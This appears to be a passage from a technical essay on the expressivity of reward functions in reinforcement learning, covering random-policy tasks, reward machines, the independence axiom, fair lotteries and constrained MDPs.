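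The range criterion doesn't help with the other two tasks. In the no-mixing task, a fair coin still does at least as well as the worse of the two pure actions. The fair-coin task has only one acceptable policy, so the two criteria are equivalent there.

More generally, under the range criterion a reward can express an acceptable set of probabilities only if the set consists of all probabilities on one side of a cutoff. Under the equal criterion it can express only three sets: p = 1 alone, p = 0 alone, and all policies.

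Whether the lost ties matter depends on what else the designer wants. Suppose she also wants the agent to take a2 as often as the threshold allows, so her combined task ranks p = 1/2 first. If she adds a reward of b for a2, the value becomes p + b(1−p). If b is less than 1, the best policy is still p = 1. If b is more than 1, the best policy is p = 0, which violates the threshold. At b = 1 all policies tie. No choice of b makes p = 1/2 the only best policy, because the value is linear in p.

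### Scores that can use the probability

Subramani and colleagues express the threshold task with a nonlinear function of the expected reward, the method that also worked for the XOR task. The expected reward is p, and the function returns 1 if p is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The no-mixing task can use the distance between p and 1/2, which is largest for the pure actions, and the fair-coin task can use the negative of that distance.

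For the no-mixing task, Subramani and colleagues use regularized reinforcement learning. At each step, this method subtracts α·F from the reward, where α is a constant and F is a function of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the current state. They take F to be the Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness:

H(p) = −p·ln p − (1−p)·ln(1−p).

The entropy is 0 for a pure action and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, for a fair coin. If both actions earn the same and α is positive, the pure actions tie for best and every mixture is worse. If α is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus and the fair coin is best.

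Regularization did not help with the XOR task, because for a deterministic policy the extra term acts like another Markov reward. Reward machines can express the XOR task in the alternating environment, but of the two methods only regularization can express the no-mixing task in this one. Neither method is therefore more expressive overall.

Miura's lower bounds can express two of the three tasks. If a1 earns (1, −1) and a2 earns (0, 0), lower bounds of 1/2 on the first reward and −1/2 on the second accept only p = 1/2. The first bound alone expresses the threshold task, and the agent gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. But no set of bounds can express the no-mixing task, because choosing by a fair coin meets any bounds that both pure actions meet.

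Comparing two independent runs of the same policy, as in the previous section, also works for the fair coin. A reward of 1 when the actions differ has an expected value of 2p(1−p), which is 1/2 for the fair coin and 0 for either pure action.

### The same choice, repeated forever

Suppose that both actions return the agent to the same state, so it faces the same choice at every step. A Markov reward that gives r1 for a1 and r2 for a2 now has the value

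V(p) = [p·r1 + (1−p)·r2]/(1−γ),

which is still a straight line in p. Without memory, all three tasks therefore have the same answers as before.

A reward machine can store the last action and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action changes. At each step after the first, the two actions it compares are independent draws with the same probability p, so they differ with probability 2p(1−p). The value is

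V(p) = 2p(1−p)·(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 2p(1−p)·γ/(1−γ).

With a discount factor of 0.9, this equals 18p(1−p). A machine that rewards repetitions instead of changes gives 9 minus this amount:

| Probability of a1 | Reward of 1 for each change | Reward of 1 for each repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 7.38 |
| 0.25 | 3.38 | 5.63 |
| 0.4 | 4.32 | 4.68 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 |

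Rewarding changes expresses the fair-coin task, since p = 1/2 has a higher value than every other memoryless policy. Rewarding repetitions expresses the no-mixing task, because the two pure actions both have value 9 and every mixture has a lower value.

Two machine states are enough for the fair coin. The machine can record only whether the last action was a1, and give a reward of 1 if it was and the next action is a2. This happens with probability p(1−p) at each step after the first, so the value is half as large but the ranking of policies is the same.

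The designer can also single out a probability other than 1/2. To make p = q the best policy, she can give 2q for every a1 from step 1 onward and deduct 1 if the previous action was also a1. The expected reward at each of these steps is

2qp − p² = q² − (p−q)²,

which has its only maximum at p = q. For q = 0.3, the agent receives 0.6 for an a1 that follows a2 and loses 0.4 for an a1 that follows another a1. A reward that depends on n successive actions can produce any polynomial of degree n in p. With a long enough memory, a designer can therefore accept any finite set of probabilities and reject all others.

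The threshold task still requires the range criterion. In this environment, a memoryless policy's value under a reward machine is a ratio of two polynomials in p. Such a function cannot be constant between 1/2 and 1 unless it is constant everywhere, so the acceptable policies cannot all have the same value and exceed all the others.

Even where memory works, the incentive near the best policy is weak. The reward for changes can be rewritten as

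V(p) = 4.5 − 18(p − 1/2)²,

so a policy with p = 0.45 loses only 0.045, or 1% of the fair coin's value. A learning agent with noisy estimates might not notice the difference. The result also depends on comparing only memoryless policies, since an agent that can simply alternate between a1 and a2 receives 9, twice the fair coin's value.

Repetition helps because tossing a coin at every step is not a mixture of "always a1" and "always a2". The even mixture tosses a coin once and then repeats the same action forever. Its value is 0 because it never changes its action. When the agent chooses only once, the two procedures are identical. A designer may want one fair toss at the start, followed by the same action forever. As in the one-choice case, no reward can rank that policy above both "always a1" and "always a2".

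### The axiom that these tasks break

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Preferences satisfy the theorem's four axioms exactly when one can assign a number to each outcome so that better lotteries have higher expected numbers. If the outcomes are trajectories, these numbers are a trajectory score.

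An ordering without gaps satisfies two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, means roughly that small changes in probability don't cause sudden changes in preference. The fourth is independence, which also came up in the office example. It means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better or whether they tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes this as a cancellation law, in which the part that both mixtures share drops out of the comparison.

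This theorem is the basis for Subramani and colleagues' earlier point that, with finitely many trajectories, an ordering that no trajectory score can express must violate independence or continuity. The one-choice environment is especially simple because every lottery over its two trajectories corresponds to a memoryless policy. In larger environments, memoryless policies produce only some of the possible lotteries. There, the theorem implies that if no trajectory score expresses an ordering of these policies, no extension of that ordering to all lotteries satisfies the axioms.

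All three tasks violate independence, as we can see by mixing each pure action with a1 in equal parts. Mixing a1 with itself just gives a1, while mixing a2 with a1 gives the fair coin. In the no-mixing task a1 and a2 tie, so by independence a1 must tie with the fair coin, although the task ranks the coin lower. The threshold task ranks a1 above a2, so a1 must also beat the fair coin, although the task says they tie. (The threshold task's sudden jump at p = 1/2 also violates some versions of continuity.)

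The fair-coin task does not rank a1 against a2, but any ranking of them leads to a contradiction. If a1 is at least as good as a2, mixing both with a1 shows a1 is at least as good as the fair coin. If a2 is at least as good as a1, mixing both with a2 shows a2 is at least as good as the coin.

Under the range criterion, the threshold task is compatible with independence because ranking policies by p satisfies all four axioms. The conflict arises only when the designer insists that p = 1/2 and p = 1 are equally good.

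### Whether anything is lost

It may matter little that rewards cannot express these tasks. Subramani and colleagues take this possibility seriously but do not settle whether some reasonable objectives violate the axioms or whether their own counterexamples are unreasonable.

The usual argument for independence relies on a lottery having only one result. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) illustrate this with someone who likes a bottle of red wine and a steak equally. This person need not be indifferent between two-thirds of the wine with a third of the steak and the reverse, because they consume both together. But a lottery delivers either the wine or the steak, and if neither is better than the other, it is hard to see what the person gains by letting a coin decide.

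The same reasoning applies to the fair-coin task. However the coin lands, the agent takes a1 or a2, and it could have taken that action without a coin. A designer who considers the actions equally good would then have no reason to require the toss.

Bowling and colleagues note that early readers of von Neumann and Morgenstern found the independence axiom implausible and were therefore skeptical of the theorem. Many alternative objectives in reinforcement learning, such as those that account for risk or combine several rewards, require giving up the axiom.

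### A fair lottery for one indivisible good

The best-known argument for preferring a coin toss comes from welfare economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. As Epstein and Segal explain, his proof assumes that individual and social preferences both satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Peter Diamond replied in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) with an example in which society's preferences seem to violate the independence axiom.

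A government has one indivisible good, and two identical people, A and B, could receive it. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin between them. Society is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. Independence then requires society to be indifferent between giving it to A outright and tossing the coin. But many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

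This is the fair-coin task, where a1 is giving the good to A and a2 is giving it to B. The coin's advantage is that A and B have equal chances before the toss, which economists call ex ante fairness. The final distribution is no better, since one person gets the good and the other gets nothing with or without the toss.

A score that penalizes inequality within each trajectory does not capture this advantage. Both allocations are equally unequal, so the expected penalty is the same for every p. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that five leading economic theories of fairness that evaluate outcomes also fail to reflect a concern for ex ante fairness when they are extended to lotteries using expected utility. The paper also shows that even very weak versions of this concern conflict with independence.

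Epstein and Segal respond by replacing society's independence axiom with two other requirements. The first is weaker than independence, while the second is incompatible with it:

- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent between mixing them with weights w and 1−w and mixing them with the weights swapped.
- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, but one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, then an even mixture is strictly better than either.

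In Diamond's example, these requirements make the fair coin the single best lottery. Giving A a one-third chance is exactly as good as giving A a two-thirds chance, because neither person has a stronger claim.

The two axioms, together with continuity and a requirement that society respect unanimous preferences, imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities, whereas Harsanyi's theorem gave a linear one. In Diamond's example, if each person's utility is 1 with the good and 0 without it, A's expected utility is p and B's is 1 − p. Any Epstein–Segal social welfare function then has the form c − d(p − 1/2)², with d positive, up to an order-preserving rescaling.

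The reward machine that gives reward for changing actions produces a function of the same form, so it ranks memoryless policies for the repeated choice exactly as Epstein and Segal's theory ranks lotteries for the single good. The machine's quadratic term comes from comparing two independent draws, whereas Epstein and Segal put the term directly into the evaluation of one draw.

Epstein and Segal reject a possible extension of the symmetry principle to mixtures of three lotteries among which society is indifferent. Under this extension, swapping the weights of any two lotteries would never matter. Randomization would then have no value, because the third lottery could be a copy of one of the others. They reject the extension because the third lottery can destroy the symmetry between the other two. They also discuss a 1975 reply in which Harsanyi argues that giving artificial randomization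 a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies.

### Making fairness part of the outcome

A common reply to Diamond keeps the independence axiom and describes the outcomes in more detail. If tossing a coin is better because it is fair, then "A gets the good after a fair toss" and "A gets the good because the government chose A" are different outcomes. A score of 1 for receiving the good through a fair toss and 0 for receiving it through a direct choice ranks the coin first and satisfies all four axioms.

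Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, emphasizes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory disregards any utility or disutility of gambling itself. On this view, a designer who cares about the procedure that produces an outcome has to include that procedure in her description of the outcome, but the theorem doesn't show that caring about it is irrational.

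A reward function would need this description to include the probability p itself. A trajectory in which A receives the good could come from a policy that flips a fair coin, one that chooses A 90% of the time, or one that always chooses A. Noting that the agent randomized would rule out only the last of these.

Once the description of an outcome includes p, the designer can give every outcome of the policy p the score g(p), for any function g, and the policy's expected score is then also g(p). All three tasks become expressible, but the axioms no longer restrict how she ranks the policies. The fair coin now leads to "A, with p = 1/2" or "B, with p = 1/2", while the pure actions lead to "A, with p = 1" and "B, with p = 0". The coin is no longer a mixture of the pure actions, so independence does not connect their values.

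Regularized reinforcement learning is a limited version of this approach, because its reward depends on the policy's probabilities in the current state. This is practical when the learning algorithm computes those probabilities itself. But somebody who sees only the trajectory can't calculate the reward, even if they remember all of it, so it is not a history-based reward in the sense used here.

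Alternatively, the environment can toss a fair coin and show the agent the result before the agent gives the good to A or B. The trajectory then includes both the toss and the allocation. A Markov reward can give 1 if A receives the good after heads or B receives it after tails, and 0 otherwise. The policy that follows the coin is deterministic, since all the randomness comes from the environment. It has a value of 1, and every other policy has a lower value.

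Including the first toss in the outcome also answers an objection to Diamond's preference. The objection is that if a fair toss is better than simply giving the good to A, then after the coin shows heads, the government should toss again instead of giving the good to A. The same argument would apply after every later toss, so nobody would ever receive the good. But when the outcome includes the first toss, giving the good to A after heads already counts as fair, so the designer has no reason to prefer another toss.

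The designer still has to rely on her model of the environment for the coin's fairness, since a single trajectory shows that the coin was tossed but not whether it was biased. She also has to decide beforehand which side means A and which means B. Suppose instead that she accepts any deterministic rule that gives A and B equal chances. Then "A on heads, B on tails" and its reverse are both acceptable, while "always A" and "always B" are not. This is the XOR task in which a coin selects the agent's only state, and no reward can express it, with or without memory.

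## When the agent's policy can also use the memory

The repairs so far gave a memory to the reward but not to the agent. An agent that learns in the augmented environment can also base its actions on the machine's state, and it may find policies that the designer never considered when she stated the task. (Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.)

Abel and colleagues raise this problem when they explain why they leave history-based rewards to future work. Their framework takes the states and actions as given, but with a history-based reward, the state space might also have to change to keep the process Markov. They accept that such rewards are worth studying.

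A history-based reward can give the original policies their values without a change to the state space. But the state space must change for algorithms that rely on a Markov reward, and the designer must then decide how her task applies to the new policies this change allows.

### From four policies to 64

The XOR reward machine's memory holds "none", a1 or a2. With two environment states, this makes six pairs of environment state and memory value, and a deterministic policy picks one of two actions in each. This gives 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies, of which only the original four ignore the memory. The 64 policies produce 16 different trajectories from s0. One of them repeats a1, a1, a2, a2 forever, which no memoryless policy can do.

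The machine makes 16 of the 64 policies optimal. Two of these are π12 and π21. Each of the other 14 produces the same trajectory as one of these two but would act differently in pairs it never reaches. Abel and colleagues say that an agent has solved an acceptable set once it has found one of the good policies. On a literal reading, an agent that found one of these 14 would not have solved the task.

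### Three readings of the task

The designer could extend the task to the new policies in at least three ways:

- **Original policies only:** she compares the listed memoryless policies and ignores all others.
- **Matching trajectories:** a policy is acceptable if it produces only trajectories that some acceptable policy could have produced.
- **Exact copies:** a policy is acceptable only if it has the same trajectory distribution as one of the acceptable policies.

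"Matching trajectories" and "exact copies" agree on all 64 deterministic policies. They disagree about an agent that tosses a coin for its first action and then alternates. Each of its trajectories could have come from π12 or π21, but neither of those policies produces both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the XOR machine gives these values:

| Policy | Value | Original policies only | Matching trajectories | Exact copies |
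|---|---|---|---|---|
| π12 and π21 | 9 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| Coin for the first action, then alternate | 9 | not compared | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Coin at every step | 4.5 | not compared | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| π11 and π22 | 0 | unacceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Does the machine realize the task? | | yes | yes | no |

No other reward would satisfy "exact copies" either. The agent that randomizes its first action has a trajectory distribution halfway between those of π12 and π21, so under any reward its value is the average of theirs and can't be below both. The same argument rules out every acceptable set that contains two policies with different behavior, provided the agent can toss a coin and remember the result.

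Randomness in the environment can replace the agent's own coin toss. In the version of the XOR task where a new coin toss picks the state at every step, a deterministic policy can start with a1 in whichever state comes up, then follow the acceptable policy that takes a1 in that state. A second policy does the same with a2. An even mixture of these two policies has the same trajectory distribution as an even mixture of π12 and π21. At least one of the two new policies therefore does at least as well as the worse acceptable policy, although neither is identical to π12 or π21.

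Under "matching trajectories", a reward with memory can express every acceptable set of deterministic memoryless policies. The machine records which action the agent has taken in each state. It gives a reward of −1 the first time no acceptable policy agrees with everything the agent has done, and 0 otherwise. Policies that produce only matching trajectories have value 0, and all others have negative values, even if they randomize or remember their entire history.

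However, this reading can change the task. In the XOR task with one state per trajectory, π11 takes a1 in s0, as π12 does, and a1 in s1, as π21 does. Each of its trajectories therefore matches one from an acceptable policy, so π11 becomes acceptable, and so does π22. In the office example, some equal-treatment policy could have produced any given interview, so every policy passes. The reading preserves the original task only if no policy the designer rejected becomes acceptable.

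A different weakness of "Original policies only" is that the agent may find a policy outside the list that is better, or equally good but unwanted. For example, the two-state XOR machine rewards only a change of action in s1, so an agent that sees the memory can repeat the pattern a1, a2, a2, a1 and receive the same 4.74 as π12 and π21. The three-state machine prevents this because it also compares each action in s0 with the one before it.

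### Alternation beats the fair coin

The repair for the repeated fair coin fails once the agent can use the memory. An agent that alternates gets 9 from the machine that rewards changes, while the fair coin gets 4.5. To alternate, the agent only needs to see its last action, and it doesn't randomize.

Rewards that target other probabilities fail in the same way. Under the earlier reward for p = 0.3, the best memoryless policy gets a value of 0.81, while a policy that starts with a2 and then alternates gets 2.84.

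These failures follow from a basic theorem about Markov rewards. In a finite environment with discounting, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. If the agent behaves optimally after its current action, randomizing that action gives a weighted average of the available actions' values, which can't exceed the largest. The theorem also applies to the augmented environment, where each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. So for any reward machine, some deterministic policy that uses the machine's memory is at least as good as every policy that randomizes.

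Unlimited memory doesn't change this. An agent that randomizes could toss all its coins before it starts and then follow the results, which makes its behavior a mixture of deterministic history-dependent policies. Its value is the average of their values, so at least one of them has a value no lower than the agent's.

If a discounted reward makes the fair coin optimal, it makes every policy optimal. The coin gives both actions a positive probability after every history, so if one action were ever worse than the other, the agent could improve by avoiding it. If the coin is optimal, both actions must therefore be equally good after every history, and the agent's choices don't change its expected return.

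The no-mixing task can still be expressed, because its acceptable policies are deterministic. The machine that gives a reward of 1 for each repetition still gives the highest value, 9, only to agents that never change their action. Such an agent may choose its first action by a coin toss, so the repair works under "matching trajectories" but not under "exact copies".

### Hiding the memory from the agent

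The designer could instead let the machine compute the rewards but show the agent only the environment's state, though this makes learning harder. If the agent has no memory of its own, it can only use memoryless policies, and the fair coin is again the best policy in the repeated choice.

Suppose an agent in the XOR task chooses every action by a coin toss. If it can see that its last action was a1, it quickly learns that a2 now earns 1 and a1 earns 0. If it can't see its last action, both actions in s1 earn 1/2 on average. This is the flat point described earlier, where the agent gains nothing by changing its behavior in only one state.

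Hiding the memory also removes the guarantee that some deterministic policy is optimal, because the agent no longer sees the full state. In the repeated choice, an agent that mostly takes a1 earns more from a2, since a2 usually differs from its previous action. Once it mostly takes a2, a1 earns more. A learner that always picks the action with the higher estimated value will therefore keep switching, while one that adjusts its probabilities gradually can settle at taking each action with probability 1/2.

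*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake in environments with a hidden component. Someone analyzing a fixed agent may add the hidden information to the state to make the process Markov. But choosing the best action for each combined state produces a policy that the agent can't follow, because it can't see which combined state it is in. The designer would make the same mistake by solving the augmented environment and expecting an agent without access to the machine's state to carry out the solution.

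Zhang and colleagues also prove that even unlimited records of behavior may not be enough to identify the hidden structure. They construct two environments with different hidden structures that produce identical records under the same behavior, because that behavior never includes the action that would distinguish them. Their positive results, including the smallest memory that restores the Markov property, apply to environments where each visible transition permutes the hidden modes. The XOR machine is not such an environment because each action overwrites what the machine had stored.

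Hiding the machine's state may not be enough if the agent has its own memory. In the repeated choice, it only needs to remember its last action. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) train agents to use a similar kind of memory. Their agent updates an internal state after each observation, and it learns the update rule together with its policy, guided only by reward. To preserve the original comparison, the designer would have to prevent the agent from using any memory.

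### Tasks with constraints

Randomness also arises in tasks that limit how much the agent may do something. A constrained environment has one reward to maximize and others whose expected totals must each reach a threshold. The designer in the previous section who wanted a2 as often as possible, but a1 with probability at least 1/2, had such a task, and its only memoryless solution is p = 1/2.

Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, compares constrained tasks with ordinary ones in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). In one example, the agent must maximize the average of one reward while keeping the average of a second at or above 0. It starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right, and only its first step counts. On the right, it has no choice and receives 1 under both rewards. On the left, staying earns 0 under both, while moving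 right earns +1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. For β = 3/4, the best memoryless policy stays on the left with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of 1/2. The best deterministic policy that meets the constraint always stays and earns half as much. The best probability of staying also depends on β, whereas an ordinary optimal policy doesn't depend on where the agent is likely to start.

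Szepesvári notes that a constrained task with n constraints has an optimal memoryless policy that randomizes in at most n states. The designer can find such a policy by solving a linear program over occupancy measures. But if the designer requires a deterministic memoryless policy, perhaps because random decisions are hard to justify to customers, even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

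Giving each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, does not always combine the constraints into a single reward that expresses the task. In the previous section's example with two actions, any weight either makes a pure action the only best policy or makes all policies tie. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weights are enough the "scalarization fallacy". He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for tasks with such constraints.

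*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of goals, those that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A fixed Markov reward can't express these goals in general. The paper recasts them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the costs.

### Multipliers as memory

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) turns the multipliers into a memory that the agent can see. Its main example has three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must go to R1 or R2, and from there it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves this, since the agent then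 spends a third of its time in each place. No fixed weighting of the three places singles out this policy.

An agent with memory can solve the same task without randomizing. It can repeat the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, spending exactly a third of its time in each place. A reward machine could penalize any departure from this cycle, but the designer would first have to work out the cycle.

The multiplier method doesn't require her to know the solution. It has two stages:

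1. **Training:** the agent learns a policy that takes both the state and the multipliers as inputs. For each setting of the multipliers, it maximizes the main reward plus the weighted surplus on each constraint, treating the multipliers as fixed.
2. **Execution:** the multipliers start at zero. After each block of steps, the system raises a multiplier if the agent fell short on its constraint and lowers it if the agent did more than required, though never below zero.

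For constraint i, with threshold cᵢ and step size η, the update after each block is

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η·(average of rᵢ over the block − cᵢ)).

With η = 0.5, a block spent entirely away from R1 raises R1's multiplier by about 0.17, and a block spent entirely in R1 lowers it by about 0.33. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain, the multiplier tracks how far the agent is behind on its time in R1. When the shortfall is large enough, the agent switches to a policy that stays in R1.

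The resulting trajectory provably satisfies every constraint in the long run with probability 1. Its expected average reward is close to the best possible, with a gap proportional to the step size. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that estimates of each policy's average reward are accurate, and that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. In a test on a larger task, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met these requirements.

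The theorem's guarantee holds only while the designer keeps updating the multipliers. It doesn't imply that the agent finds an optimal policy. In the small example, the agent keeps switching between always leaving R1 and always staying there, and neither policy is a solution. If the designer stops updating the multipliers and keeps the current policy, that policy may violate the constraints.

The method also doesn't provide a reward that realizes the task in the sense used so far. During training, the agent ignores the effect of its actions on later multipliers, so it isn't maximizing one fixed reward in the augmented environment. Its behavior can also differ greatly from that of the coin-tossing policy, even when both meet the constraints. This difference doesn't matter if only the time spent in each region counts, but a guard whose movements must be unpredictable shouldn't stay in one region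 for long.

Szepesvári proposes learning the random policy itself by gradient methods, adjusting the policy slowly and the multipliers quickly. In his simulation of the two-action example, the probability settles at 1/2. With the speeds reversed, it keeps swinging between 0 and 1. He says that most papers using two speeds adjust the policy quickly and the multipliers slowly, and that he hasn't seen a complete analysis of his version. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed similar switching when they adjusted the policy and the multipliers together, with a policy step ten times as large as the multiplier step.

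Multipliers are still the most common approach to safety constraints in reinforcement learning, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But limiting the total cost of a trajectory doesn't make every state along it safe. According to the same paper, constraining every state separately would in theory require a multiplier for each one, and so infinitely many when the states are continuous.

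### Comparing policies that depend on history

Subramani and colleagues restrict their comparison of 17 formalisms to memoryless policies, but in an appendix they discuss what changes when policies can depend on history. All their impossibility results carry over, because if one formalism can express an ordering of memoryless policies that another can't, the second still can't express it when history-dependent policies are added. Only some of their positive results carry over.

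An arbitrary ranking of occupancy measures can express everything a reward machine can if policies are memoryless, but not if they can depend on history. Two history-dependent policies can have the same occupancy measure and still earn different rewards from a reward machine. The earlier pair of agents, one tossing a coin at every step and the other only once, is an example.

Subramani and colleagues' table of results for history-dependent policies has blank cells where the answer is unknown. The blanks are all in the rows for four formalisms, two based on occupancy measures and two that combine the expected totals of several Markov rewards. Comparing the two coin-tossing agents fills in some of these cells. At every step, both agents are equally likely to take either action, so they tie under every Markov reward and discount factor, and all four formalisms must therefore rank them equally.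 A reward machine can separate them, as can the temporal-logic formula "the first two actions differ", so none of the four can express everything that reward machines or temporal logic can.

Recent work on reward machines often assumes policies with memory. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine from an agent's behavior. They treat two machines as equivalent if their optimal policies, which may use the machine's state, respond to every history in the same way. To make the optimal policy unique, they add a bonus for randomness at each step, proportional to the entropy of the agent's action probabilities.

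Adding this bonus to the XOR machine produces almost exactly the policy that separates "matching trajectories" from "exact copies". The machine treats a1 and a2 symmetrically, so the unique optimal policy chooses either as its first action with equal probability. After that, it alternates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/α)), where α is the weight of the bonus. For α = 0.1, it repeats an action only about once in 22,000 steps. A designer who uses this common objective can therefore expect the agent to randomize between the acceptable policies, and needs to decide whether that is acceptable.

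Kar and colleagues measure their agents against the best possible policy, including random policies that use the full history. They prove that the gradient of the expected reward approaches zero during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. In the XOR task, suppose the agent's internal state is random noise and it chooses actions by coin toss. Changing the policy slightly doesn't increase the expected reward, because the internal state carries no information about the last action, and changing the internal state doesn't help either, because the policy ignores it. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the value is 4.5, half of what the agent could get by remembering one action.

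## Orderings over infinitely many random policies

For any finite list of policies, some finite memory is as expressive as unlimited memory. Random policies form a continuum, and some orderings of the whole continuum are inexpressible even though a reward can express them on every finite part. Subramani and colleagues give two examples. (Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.)

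### Never leaving the start state

In Proposition B.26, the agent starts in s0 and can stay there or move to s1, where it remains forever. A memoryless policy is therefore defined by a single number α, the probability of leaving s0 at each step. The required ordering ranks the policy with α = 0 above all others, which are tied.

This ordering is natural for a designer who cares only whether the agent ever leaves. With α = 0.001, the agent stays for about a thousand steps on average, but it eventually leaves with probability 1, just like an agent that leaves at once.

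The ties are hard to express with a discounted reward. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in s0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is 10 for α = 0, 9.91 for α = 0.001 and 1 for α = 1, but the ordering requires the values for α = 0.001 and α = 1 to be equal.

The task is easy to express as an acceptable policy set, because the same reward makes α = 0 the only optimal policy, which satisfies both the equal and the range criterion. The ties among the bad policies are the only part that a reward cannot express. These ties matter in practice if training stops at a nearly optimal policy, because an agent with α = 0.001 loses less than 1% of the maximum value but is certain to leave.

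### Why discounted value cannot jump

Lemma B.28 proves that under any Markov reward or reward machine, the value of α approaches the value of 0 as α shrinks to 0. So if all positive α tie with each other, α = 0 must tie with them too.

Until the agent leaves, its history is the same as that of an agent that never leaves, so a reward machine is in the same state and gives the same rewards. The probability that the agent has chosen to leave by step t is 1 − (1−α)^(t+1). If no reward exceeds c in absolute value, the two agents' expected rewards at step t differ by at most 2c times this probability. Adding up the discounted differences gives

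|V(α) − V(0)| ≤ 2cα / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))],

which goes to 0 with α. (The bound that Subramani and colleagues print simplifies to this one.) With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values for α = 0.001 and α = 0 differ by at most 0.2, and for α = 0.00001 by at most 0.002.

This argument requires only that the rewards be bounded. It doesn't use the reward machine's finite number of states, so it also rules out every bounded reward with unlimited memory.

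If the rewards can grow without limit, a history-based reward can express the ordering. The designer gives 1 for staying at step 0 and deducts 1/γᵗ if the agent leaves at a later step t. The discounted total is then 1 if the agent never leaves and 0 if it leaves at any time, so every positive α has value 0. This works only because the penalty grows fast enough to cancel the discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for leaving at step 100 is about 37,600. A reward machine can't do this because it has finitely many states and transitions, and therefore only finitely many different rewards.

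### Dropping the discount

Subramani and colleagues express the ordering with two objectives that have no discount factor. One is the limit-average reward, which is a policy's average reward per step in the long run. The agent again earns 1 for every step it begins in s0. If α = 0, the average is 1. If α is positive, the agent spends a finite expected number of steps in s0, 1/α, so the long-run average is 0.

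The other objective is the temporal-logic formula "the agent never reaches s1", which holds with probability 1 if α = 0 and with probability 0 otherwise. Neither repair adds memory to the reward.

To compare the two kinds of averaging, we can multiply each discounted value by 1−γ, which puts it on the same scale as an average reward per step:

| Probability of leaving | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Long-run average |
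|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.092 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0 |

Raising γ makes the drop near α = 0 steeper, but for any fixed γ below 1, the reward still barely penalizes small enough values of α.

A trajectory score of 1 for staying forever and 0 for everything else also works. Subramani and colleagues prove that trajectory scores can express every ordering that limit-average rewards or temporal logic can. The ordering is therefore compatible with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including continuity, despite the jump at α = 0. The continuity axiom is about mixtures of lotteries, and a policy with a tiny positive α gives staying forever a probability of zero, so it is not a mixture that mostly stays forever.

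### What the undiscounted objectives lose

A limit-average reward doesn't depend on what happens in any finite number of initial steps. In Proposition B.29, the agent takes one of two paths to the same state and then stays there forever. A discounted Markov reward can rank the first path higher, but the two paths tie under every limit-average Markov reward. Temporal logic can make this distinction, but it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

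The limit-average reward also gives a learning agent little guidance. All positive values of α have the same long-run average reward, so reducing α from 0.5 to 0.01 doesn't increase it. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for goals such as "always stay safe" or "eventually reach the target". An algorithm that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't guarantee that the number of times its policy is not close to optimal will stay below a bound fixed in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that an agent can still learn such goals in the limit by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems.

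Using a long-run average instead of discounting doesn't remove the need for memory either. In the XOR task, the agent spends half its time in each state under all four policies. The long-run average rewards of π12 and π21 therefore have the same sum as those of π11 and π22, so a limit-average Markov reward fails just as a discounted one does.

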